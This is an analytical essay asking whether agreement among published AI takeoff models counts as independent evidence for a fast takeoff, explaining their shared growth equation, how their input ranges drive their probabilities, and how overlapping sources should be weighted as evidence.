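# Does Agreement Among AI Takeoff Models Count as Independent Evidence for a Fast Takeoff?

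## What a takeoff model calculates

In AI, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, above all at AI research, to ability far beyond it. The idea predates the term and, as the philosopher Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

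A *takeoff model* is a set of equations with numerical inputs that yields the length or speed of the period between AI that can do AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Researchers have published a series of these models since 2023, and several of them put the length of that period between months and a few years. The modelers also borrow numbers and equations from one another, and their models share reviewers and sometimes authors. How much the models' agreement is worth as evidence depends on what goes into them.

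The length of the interval matters because AI does not speed up many of society's responses much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Ord adds that larger jumps between one AI system and the next would leave fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. Faster progress also widens the capability gap between companies. If AI improved at ten times its present pace, a company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

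### The feedback loop

In this literature, AI software means everything except the hardware: training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the programs that let a model use tools. Better software gets more out of the same chips. Once AI systems can do the research that improves software, this creates a feedback loop. Their improvements let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software again.

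Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily token supply by the tokens used per run gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents, which Chan and colleagues treat as uncertain by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's systems. If the first expert-level systems need far more computation per task, the initial workforce will be proportionally smaller.

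AI could also speed up its own progress by improving hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops, through software, chip design and chip production. Many takeoff models focus on software because developers can use improved software almost at once, whereas chip factories take years to build. A *software intelligence explosion* is an acceleration of AI progress driven by AI improving AI software, with no growth in computing hardware or in the number of human researchers. Researchers in the field use *compute* to mean hardware time, whether it is used to train AI, run experiments or run AI workers.

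A loop like this need not accelerate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show why with a toy case. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. The three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the work then keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the workforce grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

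### The equation

Most takeoff models express this race in an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the research effort going into it, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. The two exponents are easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate of software:

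growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because people working at the same time repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens because researchers find the easy improvements first. If β is 1, doubling the software's quality halves the growth rate the same team can achieve.

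If the number of researchers stays constant, growth in this equation falls towards zero as A rises. Jones attributed the real economy's steady technological growth to a growing population, which supplies ever more researchers. Economists call this a *semi-endogenous growth model* because research produces the progress, but the progress continues only while something outside the equation keeps increasing the number of researchers.

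Full automation changes where the researchers come from. If software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then effort is proportional to quality, or E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = k^λ A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as software improves. If it is positive, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If it is zero, growth continues at a constant exponential rate. If it is negative, growth slows down. Modelers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

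This ratio is called the *returns to research effort*, and it has a meaning that researchers can study in the record of ordinary human research. Suppose effort and software quality have both been growing at steady rates. A steady growth rate for A requires E^λ / A^β to stay constant, which in turn requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of E. Software then grows r times as fast as effort, so each doubling of cumulative research effort brings r doublings of software quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the central published estimates between 0.8 and 4, a range that includes the threshold. (Readers who go to Ord's paper should know that he uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. His r passes 1 at the same point, but elsewhere the numbers differ.)

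The weakest step in the derivation is E = kA. If A measures only how cheaply a given system runs, the equation holds almost by definition, since halving the cost of an AI researcher doubles the number that the same budget can run. If A also measures how capable the system is, the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth, and Chan and colleagues call assuming proportionality in that case "potentially questionable". Ord points out that the efficiency version describes an explosion of *labour*, with ever more researchers of the same intelligence. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors smarter.

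### What r does to doubling times

The growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β) each time A doubles, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 100 days.

| r | β | First five doublings, in days | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold), in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 100, 119, 141, 168, 200 | 2,461 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1,000 |
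| 1.2 | 0.83 | 100, 89, 79, 71, 63 | 628 |

A thousandfold improvement takes almost seven years in the first row and under two in the last. Progress is still quick for a while when r = 0.8, and it does not jump overnight when r = 1.2.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ helps determine how sharply. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) multiplies each doubling time by 2^(p(1/r−1)) to get the next. Here p is λ scaled down because research also needs compute for experiments, which the model holds constant. The paper scales r down in the same way. Its median p is 0.3. With p at 0.3 instead of the table's 1, the ten doublings take 860 days at r = 1.2 and 1,278 days at r = 0.8. The gap between fizzle and explosion is much narrower than in the table, even though the values of r are the same.

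The doubling times in the bottom row of the table shrink so steadily that, taken literally, infinitely many of them would fit into about 917 days. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The claim is only that the curve might fit for a while before growth hits some limit, much as exponential growth fits the early spread of a population. Davidson and colleagues cite human population growth as a precedent. The population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 to 400 million, but only about 40 years to grow from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. They expect any such acceleration to be one part of an S-shaped curve.

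Davidson and Houlden model the limit as a ceiling on how good software can become on the available hardware. They subtract a little from r at each doubling so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after only a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the ceiling. Progress slows from then on, although it may already be very fast.

To get a takeoff length from such a curve, a modeler must choose a starting speed and an endpoint. Chan and colleagues start with software that doubles every 4.5 months and calculate how long progress takes to become ten times faster. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three subfields of AI. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and the answer is about 17 months. But that value of λ is odd, because λ does not exceed 1 in Jones's equation, which assumes that extra researchers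 working in parallel duplicate some effort. A λ of 1.40 would mean that adding researchers increases research output more than proportionally. Setting λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens the takeoff from about 17 months to about 23.

### From uncertain inputs to a probability

Nobody knows these inputs well, so modelers often replace each single number with a range and let a computer draw from it. The computer picks one value at random for every input, runs the equations forward, records how fast progress went, and starts again with fresh values. After many thousands of runs, the share in which progress was fast becomes the model's probability of a fast takeoff. This is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. Davidson and Houlden draw four inputs:

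- the factor by which software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research (2 to 32);
- the returns to research effort, r (0.4 to 3.6);
- the diminishing returns to parallel labour, p (0.15 to 0.6);
- the distance to the ceiling (6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress at recent rates).

In 57% of their runs, three or more years of AI progress fit into a single year. In 18%, ten or more years did.

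Such percentages largely restate the input ranges, though they look like findings about the world. For r, Davidson and Houlden use a distribution in which a value between 0.4 and 1.2 is as likely as one between 1.2 and 3.6. That choice alone makes r start above 1 in 58% of draws. Halving both ends of the range lowers the figure to 27%. The simulation is useful for combining the four inputs and showing which matter most, but it cannot reduce our uncertainty about any of them.

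The modelers acknowledge this. Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among their limitations and call the distance to the ceiling especially speculative. In the LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the two agreed that it was fair to call the range for that input far too narrow, and that a wider one would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. Tadepalli ran 200,000 draws over six inputs and got a software intelligence explosion in 49% of them. He chose the input ranges to span the published evidence, and he warns that the 49% is not the probability of such an explosion.

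Two teams that take their range for r from the same study will therefore tend to report similar probabilities, even if they write their code separately. Their agreement would show that both calculated correctly, but it would add no evidence about r beyond what the study provided. If the study was wrong, both teams would be wrong. So when several takeoff models point to a fast takeoff, their agreement may reflect one piece of evidence rather than several.

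## First step: establish what the models agree on

Before asking how much the models' agreement counts as evidence, we have to check that they agree. The estimates usually summarized as "months to a few years" are measured between different milestones, and one of the best-known figures covers a period that comes mostly before takeoff.

### Davidson's 2023 model

That figure of about three years comes from a model that Tom Davidson built in 2023 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His model extends Bio Anchors, an earlier report in which Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. Both measure AI by *effective compute*, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips supply twice the effective compute.

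Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms would keep improving at steady rates. Davidson used semi-endogenous growth equations to make progress in both depend on research effort, and he let AI contribute some of that effort long before it could contribute all of it. His main result is the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do 100% of them. These percentages refer to what AI is able to do, and he expected companies to take around ten years to put the systems to work across the economy.

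The length of this interval depends on how much harder the 100% system is to train than the 20% system. According to a 2023 review of the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson used a range of one to nine factors of ten, with most weight near four, or a gap of 10,000. For the upper bound, he compared the largest AI training runs at the time, which used about 10^24 operations, with human-level AI, which might need 10^35 or so. He took three factors of ten off that difference because existing AI seemed far from doing 20% of jobs, which left about nine. He based the lower bound on human brains, which differ by less than one factor of ten in equivalent compute between more and less able people.

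To cross a 10,000-fold gap in three years, effective compute must grow about 22-fold a year. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, which would close the gap in four years. Davidson expected faster growth because investors would spend more and AI would do part of the research. In his simulations, automation alone made the interval about 2.5 times shorter.

Davidson gave a 25% chance that the interval would last less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. These odds depend heavily on how much compute is needed to train human-level AI. His median estimate was 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. If the requirement is 10^31, the chance of an interval under three years rises from 50% to 70%. The requirement also strongly affects when human-level AI arrives, which was around 2040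 with his original settings. Later data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the three-year figure is a poor guide to what the same model would give today.

The model has sixteen main parameters and some fifty lesser ones. One of them sets how much the tasks AI cannot do slow down the rest, and Davidson took its value from economic settings he considered similar. Astral Codex Ten changed the inputs in the online version. Most changes moved the dates without removing the explosion. It disappeared under the model's "conservative" preset, and also when extra researchers working in parallel added almost nothing or when bottlenecks dominated completely.

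The period after human-level AI gets much less attention. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow in 1 to 12 months, though he said this question had not been his main focus. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a rough calculation that shows why the estimate is so short. It supposes that 20,000 human researchers double the quality of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the work is 100 times harder by the time human-level AI arrives, the next doubling takes 4 million researcher-years. But a tenth of the computers that trained such a system could run 100 million copies of it, which would finish that work in about two weeks. The calculation allows about a month. It assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without slowing one another down.

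Davidson's three-year interval ends roughly when takeoff begins. Only his guess of 1 to 12 months covers takeoff itself.

### The other models

Davidson and Houlden start measuring when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate how much progress happens in the first year after that, rather than how long it takes to reach a fixed endpoint. Their unit is a year of progress at the recent pace, from hardware and software combined. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, and only software improves in their simulation, "three years of progress in one" means six years' worth of software progress.

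*AI 2027* is a narrative scenario with a quantitative takeoff forecast, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without further help, and then how much AI would speed them up. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. He also says that the team made the takeoff forecast fairly late, mainly to explain its reasoning, because rewriting the story around a different takeoff speed would have taken a lot of work. The story and the forecast should therefore count as one estimate.

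In December 2025 the group replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model. It measures takeoff from the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI that can do all of a leading company's programming, to the arrival of superintelligence. An automated coder may still lack what the group calls *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The group defines superintelligence as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

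In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the training runs a company must complete before it can benefit from a better algorithm. The first version had left out this delay, and adding it made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The group also clarified that its forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The research organisation Epoch AI built GATE, which covers the wider economy as well as AI research. With its median inputs, human-level AI arrives in 2034.

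| Model | Start | End | Headline result | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, by value | AI could do 100% | About 3 years, then 1–12 months to superintelligence | Human-level AI by 2100; spending, chips and software all grow |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About a year | No growth in compute during takeoff |
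| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | AI research fully automated | None | About 60% for over 3 years of progress in one year; about 20% for over 10 | Compute fixed; no pauses for safety or legal checks |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025, Lifland's inputs | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 26% within one year; 43% within three | Compute grows; AI does not automate chip design or production |
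| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Somewhat slower than before | Development as fast as technically feasible |
| GATE | AI automates some tasks | AI automates all tasks | Human-level AI in 2034 | Economic effects feed back into AI progress |

### Which of these count

A workable rule is to count a model if its equations cover the period after AI can do AI research itself and its makers offer the resulting takeoff length or speed as a forecast.

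A model from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows why the rule is needed. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* cuts the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model down to 8. Thomas Kwa, who built the simpler model, says he sees it as predicting when automated researchers arrive, not what happens afterwards. Its results could still be read as further support for a fast takeoff, because most of its runs reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

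The model could hardly do more, because Kwa deliberately assumed that AI never automates all of the research. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly and humans must do the rest, the work goes 1/(1−f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%. Human labour is always the limit. Kwa also left out any separate gain from superhuman research taste. Together, these assumptions rule out a self-sustaining acceleration before the simulation begins, so the model is not evidence for or against a fast takeoff.

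Davidson's 2023 model and GATE continue past full automation, but according to the AI Futures team, neither Davidson nor Epoch claims that their model is meant to handle that period well. Davidson's remark about his focus supports this. Neither model should therefore be counted as a takeoff forecast.

*AI 2027* passes the rule, but its team has since replaced the forecast after rethinking how automation speeds up research, so it adds nothing to a count that already includes the AI Futures Model. The main entries are therefore the AI Futures Model and Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation and Tadepalli's simulation, which produces an explosion in 49% of draws, also cover the right period.

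Several recent announcements fail the test because they give dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved it to November 2027. They also found that they got similar dates for the automated coder by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speedup it gives programmers, or AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. Even if he is right, the agreement is about when takeoff would start, not how fast it would proceed.

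The same goes for the main forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). After METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, all the authors came to expect an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

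Subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can give a badly wrong takeoff length. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median dates for the automated coder and for AI better than top experts at nearly everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. In a made-up example with three equally likely futures, the coder arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2036, and the stronger AI follows in 2034, 2031 or 2037, respectively. The median dates are 2030 and 2034, which are four years apart, but the waits are six years, one year and one year, so the median wait is one year.

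Published forecasts are also often a model's output adjusted by the author's judgement. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%. His main reasons were that AI might also automate hardware research and production, and that researchers with plenty of AI labour could shift to work that needs less compute. In August 2026 Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a randomly chosen maximum length (two, five or ten years, or none) and, in a quarter of cases, a minimum of six months. These adjustments may well improve the forecasts, but the 43% is the number to use when checking whether the models themselves agree.

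The rule also leaves out people who argue about takeoff without simulating it, whose views vary more than the models' results. Davidson and Houlden mention Nick Bostrom, who found a transition of days or weeks plausible, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. People who think takeoff will fizzle have less reason to spend months modeling it, so the models probably overrepresent the views of people who take an explosion seriously.

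### Agreement on a number of years

The models don't agree closely enough on how long takeoff lasts to support "months to a few years" as a shared result. In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts about a year. In the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, 57% of runs take longer than three years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence. In some of those runs, takeoff fizzles out and further progress has to wait for more compute.

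Davidson and Houlden give probabilities for an amount of progress, so their percentages can't be compared directly with these. They do offer a rough conversion, based on an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress, or a millionfold increase in effective compute, might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs into 30 million that think four times faster. The gap in ability between each of these AIs and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between the top expert and the median one. The AI Futures group's threshold for superintelligence is only twice that gap, although Greenblatt's comparison concerns AI researchers and the group's definition covers nearly all cognitive work. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of fitting three years of progress into one at 57%, and ten years at 18%, so the chance for six years must lie between those figures. The AI Futures Model's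 26% for superintelligence within a year also falls in that range, but the range is too wide for this to be strong evidence that the models agree.

A better comparison is the probability of a takeoff at least as fast as the median forecast in *AI 2027*. That probability is 50% for *AI 2027* itself, by definition. It is 38% in the same team's newer AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs, and about 20% in Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation. These estimates of roughly the same event differ partly because compute grows in the AI Futures Model and stays fixed in Davidson and Houlden's calculation.

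Changing the start or end point can change the answer as much as changing the model. In 2023, Davidson put the odds of an interval under three years at about 50% when counting tasks across the whole economy. The odds fall to about 30% when he measures from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks, because he expects AI to automate its own field earlier, which adds slower years at the beginning. Lifland told AXRP that his median wait from the automated coder was two years to superintelligence, but 1.25 years to AI that beats top experts. People also use the same word for different milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi uses "superintelligence" for AI that can fully automate AI research, which the AI Futures group treats as a stage before superintelligence. Two people could therefore both report "one year to superintelligence" but describe periods that don't overlap, if one starts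 counting at full automation of research and the other stops there.

### Agreement that a fast takeoff is plausible

The modelers do agree that a fast takeoff has a substantial probability. The AI Futures Model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year. Davidson and Houlden give a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year. They define "fast" differently, but the probability isn't negligible under any definition in the table.

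This is much weaker than agreeing on a duration. A modeler can accept it and still think a fast takeoff is unlikely, as the AI Futures Model's 26% implies. It is also easy to reach, because a simulation's percentages largely follow from its input ranges. To get a result near zero, a modeler would need good grounds for assuming that the returns to research effort (r) are well below 1, that a lack of compute almost completely blocks progress, or that the limits of software are close to where takeoff starts. None of the modelers thought the evidence justified any of these assumptions, so their agreement partly reflects how little anyone knows.

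The models agree a bit more about the upper end. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. Ten years of progress in one year requires both that the limits on software are more than ten orders of magnitude away and that returns stay high until software gets close to them. The AI Futures group's delay for training runs also slows the fastest cases. Neither team treats a takeoff of days as its central case.

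### Agreement on a conditional

The modelers agree most firmly that if AI fully automates the research, if r exceeds 1, and if nothing else holds progress back, then each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. This conditional claim follows from the equation they share, so their agreement on it is about algebra, and the claim would remain true even if no AI ever automated any research.

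The AI Futures Model needs a more complicated condition because it separates coding from research taste and lets compute grow. The nearest equivalent is that improvements in research taste alone would make each successive doubling faster. This holds in 38% of its runs, while r starts above 1 in 58% of draws in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The modelers therefore nearly agree on the condition for acceleration, but it is met in most runs of only one model.

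The conditional doesn't determine how long a takeoff would last either, since that also depends on the starting speed and the endpoint. The AI Futures group's November update includes a toy model by Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, *conditional* on a software-only singularity (in effect, a self-sustaining software intelligence explosion). A summary can easily omit that condition and so turn a description of what an explosion would look like into a forecast that one is coming.

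The models don't agree on a number of years. They do agree on the conditional, but every modeler who uses the equation must accept it, so it isn't evidence about whether takeoff will be fast. They also agree that a fast takeoff is plausible, with probabilities between roughly 20% and 60% depending on the model and on what counts as fast. Of the three kinds of agreement, only this last one could be evidence about the speed of takeoff, and whether it amounts to more than one piece of evidence depends on where each modeler got the inputs.

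## How agreement counts as evidence when sources overlap

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a story in it is true. The second copy adds no evidence, because it would carry the same story whether or not the story was true. Counting each takeoff model as separate evidence would be the same mistake if all their results came from one source. The models aren't exact copies, though, so we need a way to weigh evidence from sources that only partly overlap.

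To update on a piece of evidence, you multiply your odds that a claim is true by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the story is that a bridge has collapsed, and the man starts out thinking this is as likely as not. If the paper would print the story with 80% probability after a real collapse and 20% otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 4, and reading the story moves his odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. He then knows the second copy will contain the same story whether or not the bridge collapsed, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and his odds stay at 4:1. If a different newspaper that was just as accurate and had sent its own reporter also printed the story, his odds would rise to 16:1, or 94%.

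### Independence given the truth

We can multiply the two ratios only if the newspapers are independent in a particular sense. They can't be unrelated, which is the everyday sense, because two good newspapers will print many of the same stories.

Over a year, the readings of two thermometers outside the same house rise and fall together because both follow the weather. This correlation doesn't weaken their agreement as evidence, because once you know the true temperature, the first reading doesn't help you predict the second. But if both thermometers hang in the afternoon sun, then whenever one reads three degrees too high, the other probably does too. This shared error makes their agreement weaker evidence of the true temperature.

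Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, state the condition exactly. Evidence A and evidence B are *conditionally independent* given the truth S if

P(A and B | S) = P(A | S) × P(B | S)

where the bar means "given". Equivalently, once you know S, learning B does not change your prediction of A.

Agreement on well-established facts need not be discounted. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that climate models should agree wherever observations settle how a process works. It isn't a problem, for example, if several models use the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. Independence matters where observations don't settle how a process works and each team has to choose its own approximation.

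A shared input can make the errors of two sources dependent, even when examining either source alone would not reveal it. Annan and Hargreaves show this with two ways of estimating climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. One uses the warming of the twentieth century and depends on the uncertain cooling effect of industrial haze. The other uses the cold of the last ice age and depends on the uncertain cooling effect of atmospheric dust. They ran a simple climate model many times with the sensitivity fixed at 3.5 °C and the two cooling effects drawn at random. The runs produced about 0.85 °C of twentieth-century warming, give or take 0.4 °C. When they drew the haze and dust effects separately, knowing how cold the ice age was in a given run did not help predict the warming in that run. When they used the same random number for both, each method alone was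 exactly as informative as before, but the ice-age result now helped predict the error in the twentieth-century estimate.

In this example, the shared input makes agreement stronger evidence. A stronger effect from haze than expected would have held back twentieth-century warming and led researchers to underestimate climate sensitivity. A stronger effect from dust would have deepened the ice age and led them to overestimate it. Because these errors go in opposite directions, the methods are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. A shared input weakens the evidence from agreement when an error in it biases every estimate in the same direction, as an overestimate of the returns to research effort (r) would in every takeoff model that borrowed it.

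Annan and Hargreaves also stress that independence depends on what the person judging the evidence knows. If you have no idea how B could help you predict A, then A and B are independent for you. They write that "ignorance implies independence". A reader who has never heard of news agencies reasons correctly when he counts two newspapers as two sources, but he should change his count when he learns that both bought the story from the same agency. Finding out where sources got their material can lower our confidence even when their reports stay the same.

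### How much several overlapping estimates are worth

For numerical estimates, we can calculate how much less agreement counts when sources overlap. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that if the sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution, a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, called the *effective number*.

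The simplest case has n estimates of the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ (rho). To find the variance of their average, add up the n variances and the n(n−1) covariances, each of which is ρσ², and divide by n²:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

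m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The effective number is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1, as with the copies of the newspaper. For any positive ρ, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many estimates we collect.

| Error correlation ρ | 2 estimates | 5 estimates | 10 estimates | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
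| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is easier to understand if we split each estimate's error into a part that all the estimates share, with variance c, and a part unique to that estimate, with variance v. Then ρ = c/(c+v), the shared fraction of the error variance. The average of n estimates has variance c + v/n. Adding estimates shrinks v/n towards zero but doesn't change c, so it can't correct a mistake that every estimate contains.

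This makes an estimate from an unrelated source far more valuable than another that shares the same sources. With ρ at 0.5, going from two overlapping estimates to ten raises the effective number of independent estimates from 1.3 to 1.8. Adding one equally accurate estimate from an unrelated source to the original two raises it to 2.3.

The formula assumes that all the errors are equally large and equally correlated. Real sources come in clusters, with some nearly identical and others only loosely related, so a single ρ gives only a rough answer. Estimating ρ is also harder than applying the formula.

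### When every report has the same source

The formula for the effective number applies to estimates of a quantity. Often, though, we hear a verdict, such as "takeoff will be fast", and want to know how much it should change our beliefs when many people repeat it.

Suppose all the reports repeat one forecaster's opinion. With probability q she is reliable and gives the true answer. Otherwise she says "fast" with probability a, regardless of the truth.

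If takeoff will in fact be fast, there are two ways for her to say so. Either she is reliable, or she is unreliable and says it anyway. The total probability is q + (1−q)a. If takeoff will be slow, only the second way is open, and its probability is (1−q)a. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(q + (1−q)a) / ((1−q)a)

With q and a both at 0.5, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so someone who started at even odds should move to 75%. If a hundred reports faithfully repeat her opinion, the ratio stays at 3, because those reports were certain to agree once she had given it. Five independent forecasters of the same quality would give a ratio of 3⁵ = 243 and move the same person to 99.6%.

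The ratio of 3 is a maximum, because reporters can garble what they pass on. If each has a 10% chance of getting her opinion backwards, one report of "fast" gives a ratio of 2.3, and two matching reports give 2.9. Further matching reports bring the ratio closer to 3 but never beyond it. Extra copies therefore help guard against copying errors.

The value of *a* matters as much as the forecaster's skill. If she is still reliable half the time but would say "fast" in 90% of the other cases, the ratio drops from 3 to 2.1. If she would say it in only 10% of them, the ratio rises to 11. A fast forecast is therefore much stronger evidence from someone who tends to expect slow progress than from someone who tends to expect fast progress.

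### The dispute over robustness analysis

The sources so far have been observers of some kind, whereas a model shows what follows from its assumptions. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether agreement between models can be evidence at all.

The argument began with *robustness analysis*, the practice of checking whether a result survives when a model's assumptions change. The population biologist Richard Levins, who defended the method in 1966, wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*). Every population model is strictly false because it simplifies something. But if several models that simplify in different ways give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from the simplifications.

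Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that agreement among models establishes a result only if we know that one of the models is true. The result is then true whichever model is right. If we know that all the models are false, their agreement proves nothing. Usually we don't know whether any of them is true, and their agreement may come from a false assumption they all share. On Orzack and Sober's view, evidence comes from observing the world, and deriving a result a second time adds no observation.

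In 2006 Michael Weisberg defended a more modest version of the method. One of his examples concerns a pesticide that kills both an insect pest and its predators. In the standard equations for predators and prey, such a pesticide *increases* the average number of pests, because they benefit more from having fewer predators than they lose to the poison. The same thing happens in models with different details, as long as they keep the basic link between the two populations. Comparing the models shows which assumption produces the result, and supports the claim that if predators and prey are linked in this way, and nothing else interferes, the pesticide will increase the number of pests. Finding out whether a particular field meets those conditions requires observing it.

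The conditional claim that takeoff modelers share has the same form. Comparing their models can show that the claim doesn't depend on incidental details, but not that r is above 1.

Even so, robustness analysis can help a conclusion indirectly. Lehtinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, argues that it strengthens the links between a result and evidence collected elsewhere. Suppose observations already support the basic relationship between predators and prey. They also support the claim about pesticides only if that claim follows from the relationship and not from some convenient simplification in the model, and robustness analysis can check this. The observations provide the support, and the agreement between models lets us apply it to the new claim.

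In 2011, Wendy Parker asked whether agreement among climate models was strong evidence for their predictions. Two of the conditions she considered were whether at least one model was likely to be right about the prediction, and whether the models were much more likely to agree if the prediction was true than if it was false. She found that climate scientists couldn't establish these conditions for the models of the time. Agreement alone therefore didn't justify a large increase in confidence, although other evidence, such as basic physics, still might.

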